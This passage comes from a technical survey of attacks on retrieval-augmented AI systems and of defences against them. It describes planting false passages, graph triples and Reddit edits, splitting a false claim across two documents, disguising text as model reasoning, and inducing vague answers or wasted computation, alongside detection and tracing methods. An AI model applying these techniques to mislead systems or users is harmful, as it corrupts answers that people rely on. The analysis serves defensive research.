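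Some designs lack even this limited protection. Ammann and colleagues' system also searches for the original question and reranks all the results against it, so a passage aimed at the full question is more likely to be retrieved and ranked highly. Scoring each passage against the sub-question that retrieved it would remove the ranking advantage, though it might also discard useful passages that only make sense alongside the whole question.

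### Indexes built by a language model

In the systems described so far, the index contains the documents' own words. In GraphRAG, a type of RAG that organises its corpus as a network of facts, a language model reads the documents in advance and writes the index. The model goes through the text chunk by chunk, extracts entities (such as people, companies and products) and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. Software then groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model summarises each community.

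For the Norvik question, the graph might link the pump to its maker, the maker to its founder, and the founder to a city. The system looks for entities whose descriptions resemble the question and collects the relations around them, giving priority to relations whose entities have many other connections. It then adds the relevant community summaries and original text. The answering model can then follow the chain from the pump to the city without a separate search for each step.

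Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphRAG under Fire* that *PoisonedRAG* works less well against GraphRAG systems, for three reasons. The search compares the question with descriptions that the model wrote, so a carefully tuned prefix may disappear when the model summarises the text. If genuine and planted statements are in the same chunk, the model tends to keep the genuine one. A false fact that appears in only one place has few connections in the graph, so it ranks low.

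GragPoison is an attack designed for graphs. It targets a relation that many questions depend on, rather than planting a false answer to each question. For example, people might ask where the founder of the Norvik pump's maker was born, which country the maker is based in, or who runs it. These questions all rely on the link between the pump and its maker, so one false link can spoil all the answers. The attacker doesn't need to see the graph, because a language model can work out the likely links from the questions.

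The planted text says that the old fact has changed and gives a recent date and a reason, so it doesn't openly contradict the genuine documents. Other planted statements link the false entity to more entities, which raises its rank. Adding three of these links increased success by 40% to 60%.

The table shows results for four sets of about 300 multi-hop questions each. GPT-4o-mini built the graph and answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the text for GragPoison.

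| Questions | *PoisonedRAG*, ordinary RAG | *PoisonedRAG*, GraphRAG | GragPoison, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Success here means any wrong answer, so the figures may include mistakes that the system would have made anyway. The comparison between the columns is more informative than the percentages. The graph lowered the older attack's success rate by 11 to 31 percentage points, and the new attack reversed nearly all of that drop or more than all of it. The new attack also needed 16% to 32% less planted text per question, because each false relation affected two or three questions on average. This reduction would disappear if the attacker's target questions had nothing in common.

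Paraphrasing the questions lowered the success of GragPoison by at most 3 points, since a reworded question still involves the same entities. Labelling the sources by trustworthiness worked better. When Liang and colleagues rated the planted paragraphs 3 out of 5 and the genuine ones 5 out of 5, success on MuSiQue fell from 89% to 46%. This defence requires someone to know already which sources are doubtful.

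### Ready-made knowledge graphs

Other systems search an existing knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. These graphs store facts as (head, relation, tail) triples, for example (Norvik heart pump, manufacturer, company name). An attacker can add a false triple directly, without relying on a language model to extract it from text.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, tested such an attack on four systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph. The simulated attacker could read the graph and add a few triples, but could not delete anything or see how the system worked. Every added triple used entities and relations already in the graph, to make it less conspicuous. The attack picked a plausible wrong answer, then added the triples needed to connect it to the subject of the question. In one example, adding a single triple that links Manchester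 to England leads a system to say that the film *Manchester by the Sea*, which is set in Massachusetts, was filmed in the United Kingdom.

The systems retrieved at least one planted triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions, but the answering model sometimes rejected a triple that conflicted with what it had learned in training. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were more easily misled.

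## Controlling sources, permissions and provenance

The most obvious defence is to restrict who can add documents to the corpus, since a retriever can't return a planted passage that was never added. Researchers have paid this defence little attention. In 42 of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues surveyed, the attack starts by putting text into the corpus. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies deal mainly with the corpus, and two of those trace planted text after an attack has succeeded.

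Limits on write access depend on the permitted writers being honest, keeping control of their accounts, and not bringing in text from strangers. The last condition is probably the least likely to hold. Even if a hospital lets only its staff add files, a nurse who uploads a supplier's brochure about the Norvik pump adds text written by an outsider.

Some systems also screen each document before indexing it, checking for signs such as odd wording or an unusually close resemblance to other documents. This only works if planted text looks abnormal. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, attacks tuned to the retriever's internals have evaded document detectors up to 96% of the time. Human reviewers also miss false content. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia that went unnoticed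 for over a decade.

### Permission checks at retrieval

The retriever's scoring formula doesn't account for who is asking. If several departments or client companies share an index, the best match may be a document that the person asking has no right to see. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, found that retrieval without a permission check leaked other clients' data in 98% to 100% of their probes.

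Such checks exist mainly to protect secrets, but they also limit how far a planted passage can spread. Without them, a malicious client could upload a false document to its own area and have it appear in another client's answers.

Many systems check permissions only after retrieving the best matches, then remove the forbidden ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which this pattern still exposed unauthorised text in 86% of queries. Systems that made the database enforce permissions leaked nothing between clients, although one of them had leaked in only 0.2% of queries before the change.

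Filtering after ranking can keep forbidden material from the model if the filter finishes before the model reads anything. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested retrieval from the stored memories of AI agents. With no permission check, 82% of the 100,000 inputs assembled for the model contained something forbidden. Checking permissions before ranking reduced this to zero, and so did a late filter. But the late filter had only 20 candidates, so it would have returned nothing if all 20 had been forbidden. Checking first also recovered about 30 percentage points more of the permitted evidence than retrieval with no check, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places.

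The cleanest arrangement is a separate index for each role, but this duplicates shared passages. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that a passage shared by ten roles must be stored ten times. A single shared index avoids this duplication but has to filter every search.

All of these checks can fail if someone reaches the index by another route. Early releases of several vector databases had no login, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Since software can reconstruct most of a text from its vector, anyone who can read the vectors can in effect read the corpus.

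The system also has to account for who will see the answer. If an assistant drafts an email from Alice to Bob with a copy to Charlie, it should use only documents that all three are allowed to read, as *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues.

Even a perfect permission check does not block a planted passage that the user is allowed to read. If an attacker emails the user, for example, the check lets the email through because the user is allowed to read it.

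### Searches that cross from public to restricted material

Systems that combine vector search with a knowledge graph start from a few matching passages and follow links to related material. If the system checks permissions only at the start, these links can lead to documents the user is not allowed to read. For example, a question about the Norvik pump might retrieve a public press release. The press release mentions the pump's maker, whose entry in the graph links to a confidential memo about selling the company. The system can then retrieve the memo, even though the memo did not match the question directly.

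The remedy is to check permission again at every link, as Xu and colleagues' Retrieval Pivot defence does. This is a form of fine-grained authorisation, which applies rules to individual records, entities or links rather than to whole collections. Another example is AC-RAG, a proof of concept for sensitive patient profiles.

Fine-grained rules also help when no single passage is secret. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that a model can infer something sensitive by combining harmless fragments from several documents. They describe defences that filter by entity and check permissions again just before the model reads the results. Systems that split questions are especially exposed to this risk because they are designed to combine fragments.

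These rules depend on the data being labelled correctly. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that defences for combined vector and graph search remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong. An attacker who can change labels therefore doesn't need to defeat the check. Using a language model to infer permissions doesn't solve this. One such filter scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms (1 is perfect), while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

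### Records of where a passage came from

A provenance record shows where a passage came from and, ideally, who wrote it and when. Xu and colleagues describe two designs that make it harder to swap a document or forge its origin. D-RAG keeps the records on a blockchain, so that no single party controls them, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence.

Neither can establish that the document is true. If a stranger publishes a page naming the wrong maker of the Norvik pump, the record will correctly list that page as the source of the claim.

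An attacker who adds text to someone else's page is harder to deal with, because most citations record only the web address. A record that says "Wikipedia" or "Reddit" covers the work of thousands of people, so a useful record would have to identify the particular comment or revision. The system would also have to keep this information when it combines texts, as in GraphRAG, where a single summary in the index may draw on several authors. A related idea is to label follow-up queries with the passages that prompted them, but this belongs to the planning stage.

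### Authority scores

A system that records where each document came from can favour more reliable sources. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), language models scored documents by the apparent authority of their source, without considering the question, and the system kept the highest-scoring ones. Without a filter, the models answered 51% to 58% of questions correctly. Filtering by authority improved accuracy more than filtering by relevance or usefulness.

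That result concerns accuracy rather than resistance to attack. Authority scores are reliable only if all the text on a trusted site is trustworthy. A malicious comment on a respected forum gets past them, just as it gets past a filter on unfamiliar websites, and may even rank higher. The scores also penalise honest new sites, and the only accurate page about an obscure product may be on a little-known site.

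### Short edits to pages that agents keep retrieving

Zhang and colleagues tested WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), an attack that exploits the standing of an existing page. The attacker adds a sentence to a user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, that repeatedly appears in search results on a topic. The sentence recommends an invented product, restaurant or service without giving any command.

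They ran it on three open-source research systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. For each system and topic, they chose the user-written page that had come up most often in earlier runs. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to that page's snippet, the short extract shown in a list of results.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
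|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text reached the agent | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the edited page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented product | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that the text reached | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The paper's abstract says that reports cited the text in 38% to 51% of cases. These figures come from the last row of the detailed results, so they describe how often a report named the product once the text had reached the agent.

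Editing three pages instead of one raised the share of reports naming the product to between 33% and 46%. The topic also mattered. Among runs that the text reached, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

The main test's use of snippets favoured the attacker. Snippets were only about 25 words long, so the added sentence made up a third of what the agent read from that page, and a real search engine might not choose the attacker's comment for its snippet. The researchers ran a second test with whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words to the end of three of them. Reports named the product in 18% to 31% of runs, even though the planted text was at most 4% of everything retrieved.

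Another test used 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from posts in online communities. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

GPT-4o-mini is far behind the models of December 2026, and a stronger model might be less likely to trust a product that only one comment mentions. For commercial systems, the researchers could only count citations. OpenAI Deep Research cited user-written pages 3 times in 748, much less often than Gemini Deep Research, so a commercial system can evidently do without citing such pages, though it may still read them.

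### Excluding user-written pages

Blocking such pages altogether stops this attack. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Its reports became slightly shorter and had two fewer citations. Their average quality score from an automated grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

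This loss looks small, but the researchers doubt that the grader can detect what is missing. Its scores depend mainly on writing quality, and the model writes well whatever its sources. For example, someone who wants to know how a cancellation process works in practice may need other customers' accounts, but a well-written report without them would still score highly.

A blocklist of the eight platforms would also miss other sites an attacker could use. Several of the study's sample reports cite the customer forum on Xfinity's own website, which isn't on the list but lets the public post. An attacker could post there instead, or publish a new website.

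Zhang and colleagues tried three lighter filters, statistical detectors that look for unnatural text, including perplexity. These did worse, scoring between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would have removed the genuine posts first.

Comparing finished reports didn't help either. Reports with the invented product closely resembled the clean reports on the same questions, more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other. This is a weak comparison because the questions differed, but a real operator would have no clean copy to compare with. Using a language model to check every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%.

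### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a planted passage gets through, the operator can still try to find and delete it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a system for this called RAGOrigin. It starts from a question and a wrong answer a user has reported.

RAGOrigin ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five texts. A language model answers the question from each group in turn, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the reported one. The process stops when the share of tried groups that reproduced the reported answer falls to half, which typically leaves at most a few dozen suspect texts. If the search covered only the top five, a planted text in sixth place could move up when the operator deletes the others.

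Each suspect $u$ then gets a responsibility score:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

$ES$ is the text's similarity to the question. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and $GC$ measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. The bars mean that all three are on a common scale. Finally, a clustering program splits the suspect texts into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

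The main tests covered nine attacks on five datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest texts and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. The clean-up reduced the attacks' success rate from between 69% and 100% to at most 1%. Each trace took about two seconds on a powerful server.

An earlier method, RAGForensics, asks a language model to judge which texts caused a bad response. It did well against attacks that cause false answers but missed up to 87% of the planted texts in attacks that make the system refuse to answer. The instructions in those texts misled the judging model.

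Tracing fixes the corpus for later users but can't help the first victim, who already has the wrong answer and must notice the error before anyone can report it. It also depends on honest reports. Someone could direct the tracer at genuine passages by reporting a correct answer as wrong, and the clustering step always classifies some texts as malicious. On the open web, the operator can block a page but usually can't delete it.

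Tracing a wrong answer to its source is harder when a question needs several searches. Suppose a user asks where the maker of the Norvik pump was born, and a planted passage names the wrong maker. The system may then take the birthplace from a genuine biography of that person, so a tool that works backwards from the final answer would probably identify the biography as the source of the error. The operator would need a log of every sub-question and its answer, and would have to trace the first wrong answer.

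### Screening by token influence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, run their check before the model answers, so it can protect the first victim. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage pushes the model towards giving an answer:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\| \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\|_2$$

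Here $x_i$ is the vector for one token, $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, and $y$ is a stock phrase that introduces an answer. The value is large when a tiny change to that vector would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the measurement with those words in place of the stock phrase. If the same influential words keep recurring, it raises an alarm.

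At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught more than 90% of *PoisonedRAG* attacks on nearly all the small models tested. At a stricter setting, the false alarm rate fell to 7.7%. A middle setting caught 88% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Phi-4-mini, and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. If attackers targeted 10 of every 10,000 questions, this setting would catch about 9 attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms.

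The false alarms are hard to avoid because genuine sources also repeat the correct answer. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages agreed, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. An attacker who plants only one passage should escape detection, since TRACE needs the same words to recur in three or four passages. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most commercial models.

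## What a planted passage does to the model that reads it

Once a planted passage is in the prompt, its effect depends on the model, and the factor $a$ in $p = r \times a \times s$ represents this dependence. In a single reading step, the model receives the developer's instructions, the question "Who makes the Norvik heart pump?" and $k$ passages. A planted passage can make the model follow a command, treat a false claim as true, refuse to answer, answer vaguely, or use far more computation than the question requires.

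### Why the model has no firm boundary

Instructions and passages reach the model as one stream of text, and the same parameters process all of it. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark who wrote each part, and their training makes them likely to follow text marked as the developer's or the user's. This is only a tendency learned from examples, so an attacker can look for text that the examples didn't cover.

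A strict rule would be hard to write anyway. If a user asks how to clean the pump's controller, the right passage is a list of instructions, such as switching off the unit and using a dry cloth. The model has to give these instructions to the user without treating them as addressed to itself.

The easiest defence is to put labels around the passages and tell the model that everything between them is data. This helps, but an attacker can write labels too. ChatInject, an existing attack used in the tests in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), imitates the formatting that separates one speaker's turn from the next. Software can delete reserved tokens from retrieved text, but it can't delete every phrase that resembles a label.

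### Training models to ignore commands in data

Developers can also train the model on prompts that contain planted commands. StruQ, an early method, trains it to respond as it would have done without the command. SecAlign shows it pairs of responses and trains it to prefer the one that serves the user. Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward:

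$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}} \times (1 - \Phi_{\text{attack}})$$

$\Phi_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the model completes the user's task, and $\Phi_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. A model that obeys the attacker gets a reward of 0, as does one that ignores the attacker but then gives up on the user's task, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. This may be one reason such training often makes models worse at ordinary tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and between 49% and 61% afterwards, depending on the method. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. Both are small models, from 2025 and 2024 respectively.

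The training examples usually come from an automated attacker, a second model that writes commands and keeps those that work. He and colleagues compared two such attackers on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working commands, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained models on each collection and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked most often.

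| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's commands | Trained on PISmith's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of clean responses | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of clean responses | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four cases, the larger collection produced the weaker model. This is limited evidence, because the results in each of the last three rows differ by only one or two of the 40 tasks. The first row shows a larger difference, 19 tasks against 11, but Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already broken them. For Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size.

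Separate evidence supports the proposed explanation. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as stating that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick in new words. He et al. sorted each attacker's collection of attacks by the tricks used, then scored how well those tricks explained the ChatInject attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds. The researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward for tricks it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60.

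They combined this attacker with training that makes the model check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who could rewrite a command about 250 times per task, seeing the result each time, succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

These tests used agents that send emails or move money, where the attacker's task is clearly different from the user's. In question answering, a command to name a particular company changes the answer the user asked for. A model that checks whether its action serves the request may not flag the company name as suspicious, so the results may not fully apply to question answering.

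### How often recent commercial models obey

Models quickly became better at resisting planted commands during 2026, although the published figures come from different tests, so they are hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, obeyed planted commands in 31.5% of attempts when it controlled a web browser without extra safeguards, and in 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, released later in the year, The Decoder reports a rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

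OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models failed on 2.9% to 3.8% of commands hidden in material that an agent reads, according to OpenAI's August figures, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol had the 3.8% rate but failed on only about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

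Injection attacks succeed more often when the attacker can make many attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt through a graphical interface against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and was still 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Since 200 attempts succeeded only 78.6% of the time, attacks must almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. An attacker with access to the same model can test passages privately and publish only one that works.

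*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are also developing tools for planting commands. For question answering, though, false evidence now looks like the larger problem, because none of these figures measure it.

### Why separation can't stop false evidence

Suppose a future model uses passages only as evidence and never obeys text in them. An honest page says that a company called Halden Medical makes the Norvik pump. If another company made the pump, an attacker could publish the same page word for word. When the system retrieves no other relevant page, the model's input is identical in both cases, so it can't reject the false page without also rejecting the true one.

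To tell the two cases apart, the system needs something other than the page's wording, such as information about the source, a second page that contradicts the first, or knowledge from the model's training. Most attacks that use false evidence are meant to overcome one of these.

### Explaining the correct answer away

The planted document in *ToxicRAG* is written to explain away sources that contradict it. It presents the correct answer as one people used to accept, describes invented events that changed the answer, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. For the Norvik pump, it might say that the original maker sold the design to Halden after a safety review, and that two regulators have updated their records. A genuine page naming the original maker then looks out of date rather than contradictory. Before publishing the document, the attacker tests it on a separate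 model and revises it if that model doesn't give the false answer.

With one planted document per question, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA, and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. It matched the best earlier attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. The four answering models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the collections were tiny. The HotpotQA collection held 200 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the planted document had very little competition. These rates are better evidence of how models handle such a story than of how often the attack would succeed in a real collection.

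Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are better at comparing sources and rejecting weak ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary false passages worked less well on systems built on these models. They therefore collected examples of the system's reasoning, extracted the recurring phrases and structure, and had another model argue for the false answer in that style. They theorize that the target model mistakes the resulting passage for reasoning it has already done.

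On 100 questions from MS MARCO, disguising the planted passage as a model's reasoning raised the success rate against reasoning systems by 10% compared with earlier poisoning attacks. It had no significant advantage against ordinary systems. The disguise includes the marker that ends a model's reasoning, which software can remove from retrieved text. The rest is ordinary prose, which is harder to filter because removing every passage that contains step-by-step reasoning would also remove material from textbooks.

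### Two passages that mislead only together

Many filters check each passage separately for a direct link between the question and a suspicious answer. *InceptionRAG* avoids such a link by splitting the false claim between two passages. One gives the attacker's chosen answer to a question about a different subject, and the other says that this subject is the same as the one in the user's question.

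For the Norvik pump, the first passage might say that Halden Medical makes the Torvay pump. The second might say that the Norvik and the Torvay are the same device, sold under different names in different countries. Neither passage names Halden as the maker of the Norvik. A model that reads both can work it out:

$$\text{maker(Torvay)} = \text{Halden}, \quad \text{Norvik} = \text{Torvay} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{maker(Norvik)} = \text{Halden}$$

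The first passage would be true if Halden makes a pump called the Torvay, and a fact-checker would then approve it. The second passage is false, but it names no company and reads like a routine note about branding.

Both passages have to reach the same prompt. If each had an independent 80% chance of retrieval, both would be retrieved only 64% of the time. Genuine passages that name the real maker also contradict the deduction, so the attack adds short endings to the planted passages. A program optimises these endings to make the passages seem authoritative and to encourage the model to connect them. With the endings added, the attack kept a high success rate even when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones by four to one.

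The attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions against a filter that looks for passages receiving unusual amounts of the model's attention. Earlier attacks succeeded at most 17% of the time. Among models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the larger ones, which usually reason better, were more vulnerable. Better reasoning therefore helps a model complete a false deduction as well as reject a weak source.

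### True answers to a different question

An attacker may not need to write anything false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in each test question so that the correct answer changed too. They then added documents that correctly answered the altered question to the search results for the original one. In one example, the user asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture, and the added document correctly names the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. For the Norvik pump, the added document might be a page that correctly names its European distributor.

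Added documents lowered the accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by an average of 5.9 percentage points across four sets of 100 difficult questions. Tongyi lost about 9 points and GPT-5 mini lost 8.5, while Gemini lost only 0.3. Gemini's loss was this small partly because the added documents helped it on one set, where it apparently used some of them as clues. Without that set, its average loss was 3.5 points.

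The worst result was Tongyi's on a question set called XBench, where accuracy fell from 69% to 52% and the model gave the altered question's answer in 27% of runs. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 3 points there. The added documents appeared in both models' search results in every run the researchers examined, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 out of 100 runs and Gemini in only 2. Whether a model opens a page seems to matter as much as how it reads the page.

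The useful check is whether a document answers the exact question, because checking facts or sources won't catch documents that are true and could come from a reputable site. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports, it adopted the wrong answer in 14% of runs instead of 21%. Accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52% to 54%.

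This effect also makes planted text harder to identify. If a company publishes an accurate page about a product that almost meets a buyer's requirements, it may be attacking the system or just advertising.

### One unreliable site among real results

The tests on small collections leave out most of what a search engine returns. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable website to real Google results in 300 test cases covering planted commands, misinformation, hidden advertising, biased content and harmful advice. The system normally received five genuine results followed by the unreliable site. If it searched more than once, the site appeared only in the first set of results.

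They compared three types of system. In a search workflow, the software searches for the user's exact question and the model answers from the results. In tool calling, the model decides whether to search and what to search for, and can search up to three times. The deep research system splits the question, searches, checks what is missing and searches again, for up to three rounds. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

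| System | Planted commands | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search workflow | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Tool calling | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

Deep research nearly eliminated obedience to planted commands, perhaps because a command has to get through several model calls with different purposes. Misinformation got through these steps much more often. Similarly, GPT-5 with tool calling, a stronger model, never obeyed a planted command in these tests, but the other kinds of bad site still misled it some of the time.

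Deep research also resisted the attack better overall because it searched more. When Dong and colleagues forced both systems to run nine searches, the attack succeeded 37% of the time against tool calling and 46% against deep research. When tool calling could choose how many searches to run, the attack's success rate stayed at about 74% whatever the limit, because the system usually stopped after a few. More searching helped in this test partly because the malicious site never reappeared in later results. It would help less if the attacker's page matched several of the queries.

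The choice of model mattered even more than the type of system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest overall rate that Dong and colleagues highlight, at 4.6%. The high rates for weaker models partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a case only if the bad site had misled Qwen3-8B, a small model, and they made each false claim about a time after the models' training ended, so no model could check it from memory.

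Search results include unreliable pages even without an attacker. In a sample of 8,933 highly ranked results, 4.3% came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. When Dong and colleagues asked a system 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, turning search on changed its answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. In one real case, ChatGPT gave a developer code from a scam page on GitHub. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

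### Refusals, vague answers and wasted computation

Some attackers only want to stop the system from answering. A single "blocker" document can make the model say that it doesn't know or can't help. An operator can easily detect this by counting refusals.

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that produces fluent answers with no useful content. The planted document about the Norvik pump might say that official records conflict and experts disagree about who makes it. Developers train models to be cautious when evidence is uncertain, so the model discusses the pump at length without naming a company. The user will probably assume the information isn't available.

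A program writes such documents by generating candidates, having a model score how useful the resulting answers are, and rewriting the best candidates until the answers are vague enough without becoming refusals. With one planted document per question, more than 79% of answers became vague and fewer than 15% became refusals. Most of the tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023 and long out of date. Newer models may be more willing to name the best-supported answer, although training them to express doubt more carefully could have the opposite effect.

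A planted passage can also waste computation. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens of working, and the operator pays for them. A passage containing a difficult puzzle, or a long series of claims to reconcile, can lengthen the working without changing the answer. If a question normally takes 500 tokens and the passage adds 9,500, the model generates twenty times as much text. The user still gets a correct answer, but late, and so has little reason to report a problem. A limit on tokens per question caps the cost, but if it's too low, the model will reach it before finishing hard questions.

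### Detecting planted text while the model reads

The simplest detector is a second model that looks for bad passages. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to screen search results, and it caught 44% of the unreliable sites and cut the attacks' success by about half. Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the answering model's prompt had little effect. So GPT-4.1-mini could recognise many bad sites when that was its only task, but it often failed to discount them while answering a question.

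Removing a suspicious passage can also remove information the model needs. Zorz notes that PromptGuard, a detector of planted commands, discards flagged material outright. If an attacker adds a command to the only page that names the pump's maker, such a detector protects the model from the command but leaves the question unanswered.

In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's answers based on planted passages had higher average token probabilities than its normal answers, and varied less when the researchers generated them ten times. A clear false statement raises the model's confidence, so checks for low confidence or inconsistent answers miss it.

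Ren and colleagues looked instead at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects each new token. They added up the attention each passage received, adjusted for its length, and converted the totals into shares $w_k$ that sum to 1. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the attention is spread:

$$H = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k$$

If five passages have equal shares, $H$ is 1.61. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, $H$ falls to 1.23. Planted passages tended to lower $H$. Given one poisoned and one clean case, a simple classifier that used $H$ and related measures scored the poisoned case higher 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset.

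All of these tests used *PoisonedRAG* passages and multi-hop questions, which normally need evidence from several places. For a question like "Who makes the Norvik heart pump?", a single genuine passage may contain the whole answer and rightly get most of the attention. Ren and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. *InceptionRAG* defeated a different attention filter by splitting its claim between two passages, so this detector might have the same weakness.

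*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first groups the retrieved passages using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages that begin by repeating the question. The third asks a language model to answer from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the first two checks lowered the success of *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. When the attacker knew the general design and paraphrased the question at the start of each passage, the rate rose to 32%. Adding the third check lowered it to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knew the filter's settings or its second embedding model.

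The third check works best on facts the model learned in training, where retrieval is least necessary. It keeps any passage it can't assess, so it would probably let through a false claim about a little-known heart pump. The exception for updates could also let through a story like the one in *ToxicRAG*, which presents its false answer as news.

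## Steering the sub-questions and the next search

In a system that searches once, a planted passage can affect only the answer. In a system that searches repeatedly, it can also affect what the system retrieves next, because the planner writes each new query after processing the earlier results:

$$q_{t+1} = \text{Planner}(Q, \mathcal{M}_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup R(q_{t+1})$$

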